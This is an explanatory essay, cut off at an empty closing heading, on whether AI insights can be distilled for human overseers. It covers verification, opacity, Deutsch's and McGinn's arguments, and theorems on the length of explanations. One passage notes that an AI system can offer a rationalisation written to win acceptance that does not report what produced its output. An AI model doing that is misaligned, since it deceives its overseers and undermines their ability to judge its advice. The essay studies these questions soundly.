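# Whether superhuman AI insights can always be distilled for human overseers

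## What it means to explain an AI's insight to an overseer

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now reach correct conclusions that the best human experts had not reached. In October 2026, for example, the AI company OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one of its internal models had produced (Heidari and Mohseni, *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, 2026). Many of the results came with proofs that software can check. An *insight* is an AI system's conclusion, method or plan that is correct and new to human experts. An *overseer* is the person, team or institution that must decide whether to accept an AI system's output. To *distil* an insight is to turn it into something people can learn in the time they have while keeping what makes it correct.

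People disagree about whether an AI's insights can always be explained to its overseers. Optimists think explanation, argument or teaching can convey any insight to the humans responsible for acting on it. Others think people will have to trust or refuse some advice without understanding it. Much of the disagreement depends on what "explain" and "always" mean, and an invented case helps to clarify both.

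A county's steel road bridge has passed every inspection for forty years. An AI system that reads the bridge's strain sensors, traffic counts and maintenance files advises closing it within the month. The overseer is the county engineer, who can find nothing wrong with the bridge. Closing it would cut a town off from its hospital, but keeping it open might kill people. In this example the advice is right, though she has no way of knowing that yet.

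### Four things the engineer might hold

She might have only the advice and the system's record. Suppose the system has recommended forty closures elsewhere, and workers who opened up the steelwork found serious damage in thirty-eight of them. People often rely on this kind of evidence. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that chess players trust engines whose moves make no sense to them, because the engines are unquestionably better at chess. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and Heidari and Mohseni say the same is true of lithium today.

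The record is evidence only about bridges resembling the forty, though, and this one may be of another type. Somebody also has to check independently whether the advice was right. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an authority can be legitimate even if people cannot follow its reasoning, provided they can assess its performance for themselves. That is difficult with bridges because a closed bridge does not fall down, so the county learns whether the advice was right only if it pays someone to take the steelwork apart.

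A *certificate* is an object attached to a conclusion that a simple, trusted procedure can check. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, illustrate the idea with greatest common divisors. With figures put in, their example runs like this. A program reports that 21 is the largest whole number dividing both 1071 and 462, and attaches two further numbers, −3 and 7. The user confirms that 21 divides both, and then that

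−3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Because 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21, any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 21, so they have no larger common divisor. A user can check this without trusting the program or knowing how it found the answer. Checking an answer can be far simpler than finding it. For the problem of pairing off as many linked points of a network as possible, the algorithm and its implementation took fifteen pages to describe, while the checker fit on one. But when Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove their checkers correct, they found that the one-page program had a fault. It never confirmed that the pairs in the answer were links in the network.

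For the bridge, the system might attach one particular way in which the deck could fold, with figures for the work the traffic load would do during the fold and the work the steel could absorb. Finding that fold among all the possible ones is hard, but checking it only requires adding up two columns of figures. If the load does more work than the steel can absorb, a bridge with those strengths will not carry that load. The engineer then has *verification*, meaning she has established that a conclusion is correct, whether or not she grasps why. But she has verified only the calculation, which would come out the same even if the strength figures did not match the steel actually in the bridge. Heidari and Mohseni make the same reservation about formal proof, which shows that a statement follows, given the way somebody formalised it and a trustworthy checker.

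Or the system writes out sixty pages of reasoning, and the engineer checks them and finds each step sound. She can now object to a particular step, which neither the record nor the certificate allowed. For example, the reasoning on page 31 may depend on forty-tonne lorries using a road where the county banned them years ago. But she can agree with every step without seeing how the steps fit together. Heidari and Mohseni observe that even a mathematician can confirm each line of a proof and be sure of the theorem, yet be unable to say what makes it true. The philosopher Strevens (2024) argues that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation as well as possessing it, and he takes grasping a property to be roughly an ability to recognise instances of it. An engineer who agrees on page 12 that a certain pattern of strain weakens the hangers, but could not recognise that pattern in next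 month's readings, possesses the explanation but has not grasped it.

*Understanding* means grasping why a conclusion holds well enough to apply it, predict related cases and notice when it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. A similar test for the county engineer would be to give her the readings for a second bridge, before the system has advised on it, and ask whether it should stay open. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging AI teaching in general by whether scientists taught by an AI system can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. An overseer could pass a version of this test by learning to mimic the system, including its mistakes,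 so the test should check whether she can predict what the bridge will do and therefore notice when the system gets one wrong.

The four don't build on one another in a fixed order. For example, an engineer may understand well how hangers of this type fail but have no way to check whether these particular ones are failing.

### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Suppose the engineer asks for the reasoning and gets nothing she can use. Rost distinguishes two explanations. One is *opacity*, where people lack the tools or access to see the reasoning. The other is *incomprehensibility*, where they could see all of it and still not follow it. His example of opacity alone is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It is a simple statistical model, and anyone competent in statistics could presumably have followed its reasoning if the developer had not kept it hidden by claiming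 trade secrecy.

If the maker of the bridge system withholds the model, or nobody yet has a method for reading its internal states, the engineer faces opacity. Disclosure or progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may solve that problem. But if the full reasoning weighs several million small interactions between temperature, traffic and corrosion, none of which matters much alone, she could have all of it printed and still not understand it. Carter means this second problem when he distinguishes seeing inside the models from understanding what comes out of them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts that mathematics will soon supply examples of this, with proofs too intricate for any human to understand in a lifetime.

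Older philosophical work uses "opacity" more broadly, which causes some confusion. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X does not then know all the elements of it that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if X, given X's nature, could not know them all. Essential opacity is close to Rost's incomprehensibility, but "could not" can be read more or less strictly. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes Humphreys to mean practical impossibility, which depends on an agent's limited time, money and computing power. The same printout may therefore be essentially opaque to a county engineer but not to a national laboratory, which has more of all three.

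### What "can always be distilled" leaves open

The claim leaves open who has to understand the insight. It could be the motorists who lose their route, the engineer, or a team. Heidari and Mohseni hold that a group can understand what no single member grasps in full. They require that the human members divide the understanding among themselves and that the community as a whole can check and contest the result, because group understanding would be an empty phrase if no member had to grasp anything. A metallurgist, a traffic modeller and a structural engineer might jointly understand the closure on these terms, though that would not necessarily help the council that votes on it.

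The time an overseer has changes the claim just as much. The engineer has a month to decide, and she has other bridges to work on. *Update Opacity* (2026) stresses that people who use AI systems often work under constraints of time, role, institutional authority and workflow. An explanation that took a doctoral student four years to extract would be a real distillation for structural engineering and might save bridges in the next decade, but it would come too late for this decision.

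An explanation may also contain errors. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that advanced AI systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would fail to understand some of the explanations the systems could give. The second claim depends heavily on his definition, repeated in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which concerns *completely* understanding an explanation that is 100 per cent accurate. Much of ordinary science would fail that standard. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules exert no long-range forces on one another, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens accounts for this by saying that the neglected forces make no difference to the behaviour in question.

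How much error an account can tolerate therefore depends on what people will use it for. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) compares a theory to a subway map, which is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens and useless for finding the hills. "Water is getting into the hangers" may be all the engineer needs to know about this bridge, but it may mislead her about a sister bridge whose hangers are made of a different steel. If an insight is incompressible, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the insight itself, any short account must leave something out or get something wrong, and she will want to know whether that affects a question she has to answer.

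Finally, "always" may cover every truth or only those on which people must act. The same essay observes that no useful summary of a gas preserves which molecule will hit a particular patch of glass at noon. Nobody's safety depends on that fact, but if "always" covers every truth, one such example refutes the optimist. If it covers only truths that people must act on, the opponent needs a case like the bridge, where the advice matters and no adequate account of it will reach the overseer. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) works with a modest, practical demand. On its analysis, people want justification to an extent, enough for those who use an AI system to explain the decisions they based on it.

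The sentence "AI insights can always be distilled" can mean very different things depending on these conditions. It is a modest claim that some team, given a century, could work out roughly why the bridge needed closing. Few people would defend the claim that any motorist could learn everything the system has found within the month and without error. Two people who assume different conditions can therefore disagree about the sentence even if they agree about what could be explained in every actual case.

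### The two positions at their strongest

The best version of the optimistic view is that for any insight people must act on, some group of humans can come to understand it in time, through an explanation whose errors don't affect the decision. *Strong uncontainability* illustrates this well, though the essay more often supports the other side. A tenth-century householder who saw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner would not expect it to cool a house, because he wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. Schools now teach these things to children whose brains are no different from his. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* raises the possibility that superhuman chess is also understandable, since people can watch AlphaZero's games and see what it is doing, even where its style is alien.

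Philosophers dispute how far one person can convey understanding to another by telling. Myles Burnyeat held that a person can impart knowledge by stating a known fact, but does not impart understanding just by expressing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view along with replies from others, who think understanding can be passed on in much the same way as knowledge if the listener has the right conceptual background. Optimists therefore expect that an insight nobody can yet explain can be explained with more work. An AI teacher might be unusually good at supplying the background a listener needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that such a system model what each scientist already knows and adapt its teaching to fit, and Carter calls for separate systems dedicated to explanation rather than discovery.

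The opposing position can grant that much of this teaching will succeed, and claims only that some insights on which people must act will be beyond it. The reasons need not involve hostile or secretive machines. Rost argues that a system whose advantage comes from cognitive operations humans cannot perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans can follow. Training also does not necessarily push towards clarity. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the reward that matters most in mathematics is the proof checker's verdict, which does not depend on whether anyone can read the proof. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), which argues for demanding explanations, concedes that some discoveries might rest on new mathematics that AI systems could communicate to one another but not to people. The air conditioner example also supports this position,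 since tenth-century observers could not have anticipated it even though its inventors were human too. *Strong uncontainability* asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

Even if people could learn any single insight, AI systems may produce insights faster than people can absorb them. The share of verified findings that anyone understands would then fall, as Heidari and Mohseni point out. Insisting on reasons might not help, since a system can supply a rationalisation, a justification that is written to win acceptance and does not report what produced the output. On this view, the county engineer should expect that she will eventually have a month to decide on a bridge for which she has a good record and a certificate that passes, but no explanation she can follow.

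## Arguments that humans can in principle understand anything

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained, and he has added to the argument in interviews. If he is right, humans could come to understand every insight an AI system reaches, and an overseer who doesn't yet understand one lacks only time or teaching.

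### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the premise that the world is explicable. *David Deutsch’s worldview*, a reader's notes on the book, supports this by arguing that if something had no explanation, that fact would itself have an explanation, because it would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.

He then claims that humans are *universal explainers*, able to reach any explanation that any other being could. He told Nautilus that life without this ability can only hold knowledge of things that affected whether some gene spread, while explanatory knowledge is universal. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, that the ability does not come in degrees. He thinks any species that kept campfires had it, probably as far back as *Homo erectus*.

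The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if Rees means brains are too slow or hold too little, people can use computers, much as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means that no such aid would help, Deutsch regards the claim as an appeal to the supernatural, since a realm that only superhumans can explain is no better supported than the Greek gods.

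Deutsch concludes from this that AI systems could differ from people only in speed and memory. In *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can extend both, because anyone who builds a computer faster than a brain can use the same technology to speed up brains. He similarly argues that technology could supply any special hardware that some kinds of thought might need. For example, if a person were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace it.

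### Running any program and explaining anything

A computer is *Turing complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine could compute whatever any other machine of his type could, and conjectured that nothing could compute more. Deutsch says he has since proved the conjecture on the assumption that quantum theory is true. Human brains are Turing complete, since a person with enough paper and time can follow any program line by line.

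Deutsch distinguishes explanatory universality from Turing completeness. He told Carroll that Turing completeness is a property of hardware and fairly uncontroversial, while explanatory universality is a property of software and very controversial. His admirers sometimes conflate the two. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives explanatory universality from Turing completeness, concluding that "Reality can be computed and therefore explained."

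The bridge example shows why that inference fails. Suppose the AI system performs a billion multiplications to reach its advice to close the bridge. The engineer could do them by hand in a little over three hundred years, working without sleep at one every ten seconds. She would reach the same answer but know no more about the reason for it than before. The philosopher John Searle made the same point with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He need not understand any Chinese, however good his answers are.

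Deutsch's own examples also count against the inference. He describes ordinary laptops as Turing complete, but they explain nothing. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, so on his account apes have adequate hardware but still cannot explain anything.

Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) raises a related difficulty about learning. Logicians have shown how to build processes of any complexity from a few simple operations, but Fodor argued that it does not follow that a mind could acquire all those processes from experience. A child, for example, may not hear enough speech to assemble a language parser, even though an engineer could build one from simple parts. Fodor was attacking the theory that minds develop by associating ideas, so his argument does not prove that some explanations are beyond human learning.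 But it means Deutsch needs a further reason to think people can get from the software they have to the software an explanation requires.

Deutsch argues from what he calls the principle of optimism, which says that everything the laws of physics do not forbid is possible, given enough knowledge. Suppose physics permitted some achievement that people could not manage whatever program they ran in their brains. They could then test the theory that it was impossible, and the impossibility would turn out to be a law of physics, which contradicts the supposition. Deutsch told Carroll that he thought his argument was watertight.

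The argument shows at most that any barrier to human understanding must follow from the laws of nature. "No human brain can grasp this theory" might be true because of physics and the way human brains are built, just as physics and the anatomy of dogs explain why no dog plays the violin. The principle does not establish which generalisations of this kind are true. It also covers every program a brain could run, including ones that somebody would have to install by rewiring neurons, whereas a person trying to understand an AI system's advice has to start from the mind she already has.

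Deutsch admits that he has no rigorous definition of explanatory universality, and he thinks nobody could give one, because people can always invent new modes of explanation. Without a definition, nobody can prove the claim the way Turing proved his. Deutsch also concedes to Carroll that people cannot discover much of mathematics, though he conjectures that they can discover all the interesting parts. This concession doesn't matter much for AI insights, because once a system has found a proof, the only question is whether people can follow it.

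### Natural limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), which predates Deutsch's book, directly answers his charge that any limit on human understanding would be supernatural. McGinn says that a type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to understand that theory. He writes, "Representational power is not all or nothing." Minds are biological products, and what is closed to a monkey may be open to a human.

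McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas can only be copies of what it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could not explain anything that atoms cause. It might notice that solid objects needed explaining, but they would always baffle it. Yet there is nothing magical about atoms, and a different kind of mind could explain both the objects and why the first mind was baffled. McGinn thinks humans are in a similar position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains it, but people cannot find that property by introspection, which presents experiences without showing how they depend on the brain. He also argues that anyone who had the full theory would grasp what echolocation is like for a bat, which he thinks humans cannot do.

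McGinn credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with a distinction between *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which systematically elude them. Fodor uses the more general term *epistemic boundedness* for the condition in which a mind's make-up significantly constrains the beliefs it can entertain. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) lists several sources of such limits. A mind may lack the concepts needed to state a hypothesis, or it may be limited by its syntax, by how it arrives at hypotheses, or by how the brain implements its thinking.

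Evolution gives some reason to expect limits like these. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes, so Rees's view is more scientific than Deutsch's. This makes limits plausible but doesn't identify any, and people who claimed to have identified one have a poor record. John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond human minds. McGinn admires Locke's reasoning but accepts that Locke now looks wrong. He also grants that a long history of failure to solve a problem is suggestive but hardly conclusive. People who cannot answer a question have no reliable way to tell whether it is beyond human understanding or needs another fifty years of work.

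Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn's evidence does not support his conclusion. McGinn shows that people cannot make intuitive sense of how a brain produces consciousness, and infers that they cannot reach the true theory. Vlerick and Boudry reply that people can have a true theory without grasping it intuitively. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever find that natural, yet physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe the behaviour of particles accurately. The *Scientific American* column also says that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense, but takes this as a sign that science is reaching a cognitive limit, whereas Vlerick and Boudry count it as a success.

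A physicist who can apply the equation to new cases and recognise when it breaks down has most of what an overseer needs from understanding, even if the equation never feels natural to her. If only a computer could apply a theory, and people accepted it because it had passed every test, they would at best have verified it without understanding it. Vlerick and Boudry's argument covers both situations, so it is less reassuring about AI advice than about physics. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the human mind can understand everything. McGinn's thesis remains in dispute, and *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends it against another critic, Kriegel.

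Much of the worry about closure is that humans might never come up with the right theory. An AI system could supply that theory, so limits on human discovery would matter less, and the remaining question would be whether people could use it. A successful system also weakens Deutsch's comparison with the Greek gods, because a system with a good record on bridges has probably detected something real, whereas nobody had evidence for Persephone. But its record doesn't show that the explanation is beyond human understanding, since the explanation may only be long or badly presented.

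### Patel's objection

Patel pressed Deutsch on differences among people. He cited a national survey of adult literacy in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level, which he described as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. If these people cannot explain quantum computing, he asked, isn't the theory of universal explainers wrong?

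Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage severe enough to count as a hardware limit, but that nothing affecting 24 per cent of a population could be one. He said the rest differ in software, including what they know, what they want and the culture they grew up in. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn many features of a civilisation before quantum computing made sense to them. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

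Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which he thought hardware explained better. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured. He gave the example of a trait that twins share affecting how adults treat them between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. This is possible, but he did not identify the trait, and people could defend almost any theory against almost any correlation by proposing an unknown cause.

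The question about overseers does not depend on who is right about twins. Deutsch also mentioned a man who often says he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said that nothing in the man's brain prevents him, but that he never will speak it because he will never want it enough to learn it. So in Deutsch's sense, a person *can* understand something he will certainly never understand. The county engineer can understand the AI system's reasoning in that sense, even if doing so would take a different education and career.

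### Extra hardware and extra people

Deutsch's answer to limits of speed and memory is to add more of both, but the additions help a person understand something only if she can use them in her own reasoning. Einstein used pencil and paper to record intermediate results, which he then read and reasoned from. A computer helps an engineer in the same way if it returns results she can use in her own thinking, such as the load on each hanger. If it does all the reasoning and returns only the verdict, she still doesn't understand the reasons for it.

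Deutsch imagines added hardware that becomes part of the person's own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human brains so easily. Even if someone could, the engineer with the expanded brain might understand the closure perfectly and still be unable to explain it to the council. Similarly, a physicist could not explain to her five-year-old self why group theory matters for semiconductors, even though the child could learn to carry out many of the individual steps. If AI systems designed the implant, the engineer would also need a reason, from a source other than the implant, to believe that the sense of understanding it gave her was accurate.

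Groups are a more practical way to extend a mind, and Deutsch relies on them when he tells Carroll that a tradition can continue work beyond one lifetime. Whether a team understands something that no member does depends on how the reasoning is divided among them. Suppose the metallurgist finds that the hangers lose strength in hard frost, the traffic modeller finds that the heaviest lorries cross at dawn, and the structural engineer works out the combined effect. None of them could do the others' work, but each can question what the others report, and together they could predict which other bridges are in danger and notice if a prediction failed. It seems reasonable to say that this team understands the closure.

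If a thousand clerks divided the billion multiplications among themselves, each would understand his own sums, and the office would produce the right advice in about four months. But to tell a councillor what would change if the county banned lorries at dawn, the clerks would have to run the whole calculation again. The office would not meet Heidari and Mohseni's condition for group understanding, because the clerks would have divided only the labour. A team can therefore understand reasoning too large for one person if the parts make sense separately and people can pass short, meaningful results between them. If millions of small interactions matter only in combination, hiring more people speeds up the calculation, but still nobody can explain why the bridge should close.

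Some philosophers appeal to other people in a different way, answering Fodor that someone can acquire a concept by deferring to experts or instruments. A mind's inborn stock of concepts therefore need not limit what it can think about. A councillor can have thoughts about metal fatigue because metallurgists know what it is. This may well refute the claim that people cannot entertain some hypotheses, but deference is too weak to count as understanding. If it did count, the councillor could understand the AI system's advice just by deferring to the system, and so could everyone else, including people who could not tell good advice from bad.

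### A thousand years of study

If an explanation of the bridge closure took a thousand years to learn, with each generation of engineers teaching the next, Deutsch would be right that people can understand it, since he allows for this kind of tradition. But that would not help the county engineer, who would still have to decide within the month. If Deutsch is wrong and there are theories humans can never understand, she may be no worse off, because this bridge may not involve any of them.

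Arguments about what is possible in principle can refute the claim that humans are certain to fail, or certain to succeed, at understanding an insight, but none of these arguments sets a limit on how long success would take. That time matters to an overseer with a deadline, and it depends on how long the explanation has to be and how quickly people can learn it. Mathematicians have theorems about how long explanations must be, and the AI proofs of 2026 are early test cases for how quickly people can learn them.

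## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

Several theorems about the minimum length of explanations start from a counting argument. There are many more things to describe than short descriptions, so some things are incompressible, meaning that they have no description much shorter than themselves.

### Counting rules and texts

Suppose an AI system decides whether to close a bridge from the answers to twenty yes/no questions, such as whether any hanger is cracked. Twenty questions have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. A rule gives a verdict of "close" or "keep open" for each set, so the number of different rules is

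2^1,048,576.

If a page holds 2,000 characters at 8 bits each, ten pages hold 160,000 bits. The number of texts of up to that length is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^160,000 = 2^160,001 − 1.

Each text can describe at most one rule exactly, so even if every text described a different rule, fewer than one rule in 2^888,575 would have an exact ten-page description. Sixty-six pages could describe any rule by listing all its verdicts as ones and zeros, but few people would learn much from such a list.

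This does not settle whether people can explain AI insights, because nobody picks the rules they care about at random. "Close the bridge if at least three answers are yes" is one of the 2^1,048,576 rules and fits on one line. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that people can predict how a gas expands without tracking its particles, and argues that the world is intelligible only because it allows such coarse accounts. If hangers fail mainly because of rust and heavy loads, a good rule for closing bridges probably has a fairly short description too.

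Yampolskiy relies on the counting argument to claim that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable. He treats an explanation as a compressed version of the model and data behind a decision, and notes that no method can compress everything without loss. That is true, but it doesn't show that real systems make any incompressible decisions. He adds that a system limited to compressible decisions would not make the best ones, but this follows only if the best decisions are incompressible, which he still needs to show.

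### Exact copies of a whole system

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies similar reasoning to individual systems. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into the other.

Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people, meaning K(g) is below some limit. The *complexity gap theorem* is that if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g differ on at least one input.

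To prove this, suppose g matched f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler than f.

The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definitions, but Rao uses "explanation" to mean a working copy of the system. The county engineer could use an exact copy to predict the system's advice about any bridge and still not know the reasons for it, as with the billion multiplications. A metallurgist could tell her why these hangers are failing without being able to predict the system's advice about other bridges.

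K(f) also has little to do with the size of a neural network. A network with a billion weights that has learned to add two numbers computes a function that a one-line program could compute, and Rao notes that simple functions have equally simple exact explanations. Nobody has a general method for computing K(f), so the engineer cannot calculate whether her system's rule is too complex for her.

### Approximate accounts

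f and g might differ on only one input in a million. Suppose the system's rule is "close if at least three answers are yes", apart from 30,000 exceptions that follow no pattern. That one sentence gives the right verdict for 97 per cent of the possible sets of answers. An exact description must also identify the exceptions, which takes about 196,000 bits, or just over twelve pages. The engineer can rely on the sentence unless her bridge is one of the exceptions. Rao therefore measures both the average error over inputs that occur in practice and the worst-case error.

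Almost no randomly chosen rule has even a rough ten-page account. Any given text agrees with a random rule on about half the inputs, as coin tosses would. The chance that it agrees on at least three quarters of the million inputs is below 2^−189,000. There are fewer than 2^160,001 texts of ten pages or less, so the chance that any of them agrees that often is below 2^−28,000.

Rao states this result for much longer texts, almost as long as the full list of verdicts, but it is false for texts of that length. A text could list the correct verdicts for 60 per cent of the inputs and assign the rest whichever verdict is more common among them. It would then be wrong on at most 20 per cent of all inputs.

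Many AI systems work with measurements instead of yes/no answers. For systems whose output changes only gradually as the measurements change, Rao describes a way to build an approximate account by dividing the range of possible inputs into boxes so small that the output hardly changes inside any of them, then listing one output per box. With ten divisions for each measurement, a bridge with 1,000 sensors needs 10^1,000 boxes. If ten quantities, such as temperature and traffic, determine all the readings, about 10^10 boxes are enough.

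Ten billion entries are still too many to read, and Rao concludes that systems with many inputs are particularly hard to explain. But the method only gives a sufficient length, and a shorter description may exist. For a system that reports the average of its 1,000 readings, the method would need a vast number of boxes, yet one line describes the system exactly. The average is also a counterexample to Rao's claim that every gradually changing function with many inputs needs a long description.

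### Explaining one output

The engineer needs an explanation of one piece of advice, which has less to cover than an explanation of the whole system. Rao shows that an explanation limited to inputs near a given one can always be at least as accurate there as an equally long explanation of the whole system, because the general explanation also works locally. Rao also claims that local explanations stay very short even over wide neighbourhoods, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store the local outputs.

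Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a theorem that applies to individual inputs. They conclude that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The system works in a complex environment.
- The system performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation of its behaviour.
- The explanation is completely faithful to that behaviour.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every output the system might give. People more often call an explanation faithful if it reports the considerations that actually produced the output. A full copy of the system's code and weights would meet Suzuki and Wang's definition without stating any considerations, but "I advised closure because the hangers are corroded" would not meet it, even if it were perfectly honest.

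Let x be an input and y the correct output. Let Q be the probability that the system gives y in response to x, and let E be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x. Let C be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Leaving out a fixed constant, Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log₂ Q + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C.

A standard coding argument shows why. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible output and assign shorter code words to likelier outputs, so that the code word for y takes about −log₂ Q bits. The explanation and the code word together are enough to reconstruct y, so they form a program for y, which cannot be shorter than C. The 2 log₂(E + 1) bits mark where the explanation ends and the code word begins.

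For example, suppose the correct output is a repair schedule that takes a million bits to specify, even for someone who has the sensor readings. A good system might produce exactly that schedule with probability 1 in 1,024, so −log₂ Q is 10 and the explanation must be at least about 999,950 bits long, or 62 pages. A far worse system, which produces the schedule with probability 1 in 2^900,000, could have an explanation of about six pages.

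Suzuki and Wang assume only that an explanation must be short enough to read, and they leave interpretability undefined. They calculate that someone reading nonstop at an ordinary speed of 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion weights, small by 2026 standards, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format, which would take four years to read. They also consider long texts that are easy to understand because they are repetitive, such as "01" written out a million times. These still fit the assumption, because a one-line program can replace them.

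The theorem does not rule out explaining the advice the engineer received. A tiny program can print "close the bridge", so C is close to zero and the inequality puts no useful lower limit on E. The theorem matters for long outputs such as repair schedules and proofs, but it sets a standard for them that human understanding rarely meets. A mathematician can understand a proof well without being able to reproduce its wording or say how likely the system was to choose it. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter in an application. They leave limits on explanations that are not fully faithful to future work.

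### A system reasoning about itself

Overseers may prefer to rely on a system that never makes mistakes. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under strict definitions, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution, so one such problem that it can never solve disqualifies it.

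In the simplest version of the proof, a system called A judges whether computer programs eventually stop. A itself always stops, and it always gives the same answer for the same program. Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A's answer is "it stops", the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once.

If A answered "it stops", A would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer, and the program therefore stops. People who trust A to be accurate can therefore prove that the program stops, although A can never give that answer. Retraining A to handle this program does not help, because someone can write a new program that queries the retrained system about the new program's own behavior.

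This is almost the reverse of the engineer's worry that the system knows something she cannot grasp, because here people can easily prove something that the system cannot state. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They distinguish their result from an older argument by Roger Penrose and John Lucas that human minds surpass all machines. A central objection to that argument is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

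Another of their theorems concerns the length of proofs more directly. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that is still running after T steps. A must work for almost T steps before it can output this result, but people who assume that A is accurate have a proof of it whose length does not grow with T. An overseer could not use this proof to decide whether to trust A, because the proof assumes that A is accurate.

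### Short theorems with enormous proofs

In 1936, the logician Kurt Gödel announced what is now known as his speed-up theorem. It concerns formal systems, each with a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving theorems from them. Gödel found that some theorems have dramatically shorter proofs in a suitable stronger system. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a theorem whose shortest proof has length n in the stronger system but more than f(n) in the weaker one.

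A statement can have only very long proofs in one system but a short proof in a stronger one. Let G be the statement "G has no proof in system S with fewer than 10^100 symbols", and suppose that S is free of contradictions and strong enough to check its own proofs. If S had a proof of G that short, S could also check that proof and conclude that G is false, contradicting itself. So G has no such proof, and G is true. S can prove G by checking that no string of fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of G, but that proof has more than 10^100 symbols. In a stronger system, with the extra axiom that S is free of contradictions, the argument above that G is true becomes a short proof of G.

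Even a very strong formal system would not make every proof readable. Suppose there were a computable limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, based on the length of the theorem. A computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement in a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. So for any computable limit based on a theorem's length, every such system has theorems whose shortest proofs exceed it.

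Logicians built G to show this effect, but proofs of ordinary facts can shrink in a similar way. If 101 pigeons occupy 100 holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in *resolution*, a simple proof system that many automated reasoning programs use, proofs of this principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. Yet a child who can count sees at once that it is true. Resolution has no built-in notion of number, so its proofs must combine statements about which pigeon is in which hole. An enormous AI proof might similarly become readable once someone found the right concept, though the overseer would also need a reason to accept any new axiom that the concept required.

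### Processes without shortcuts

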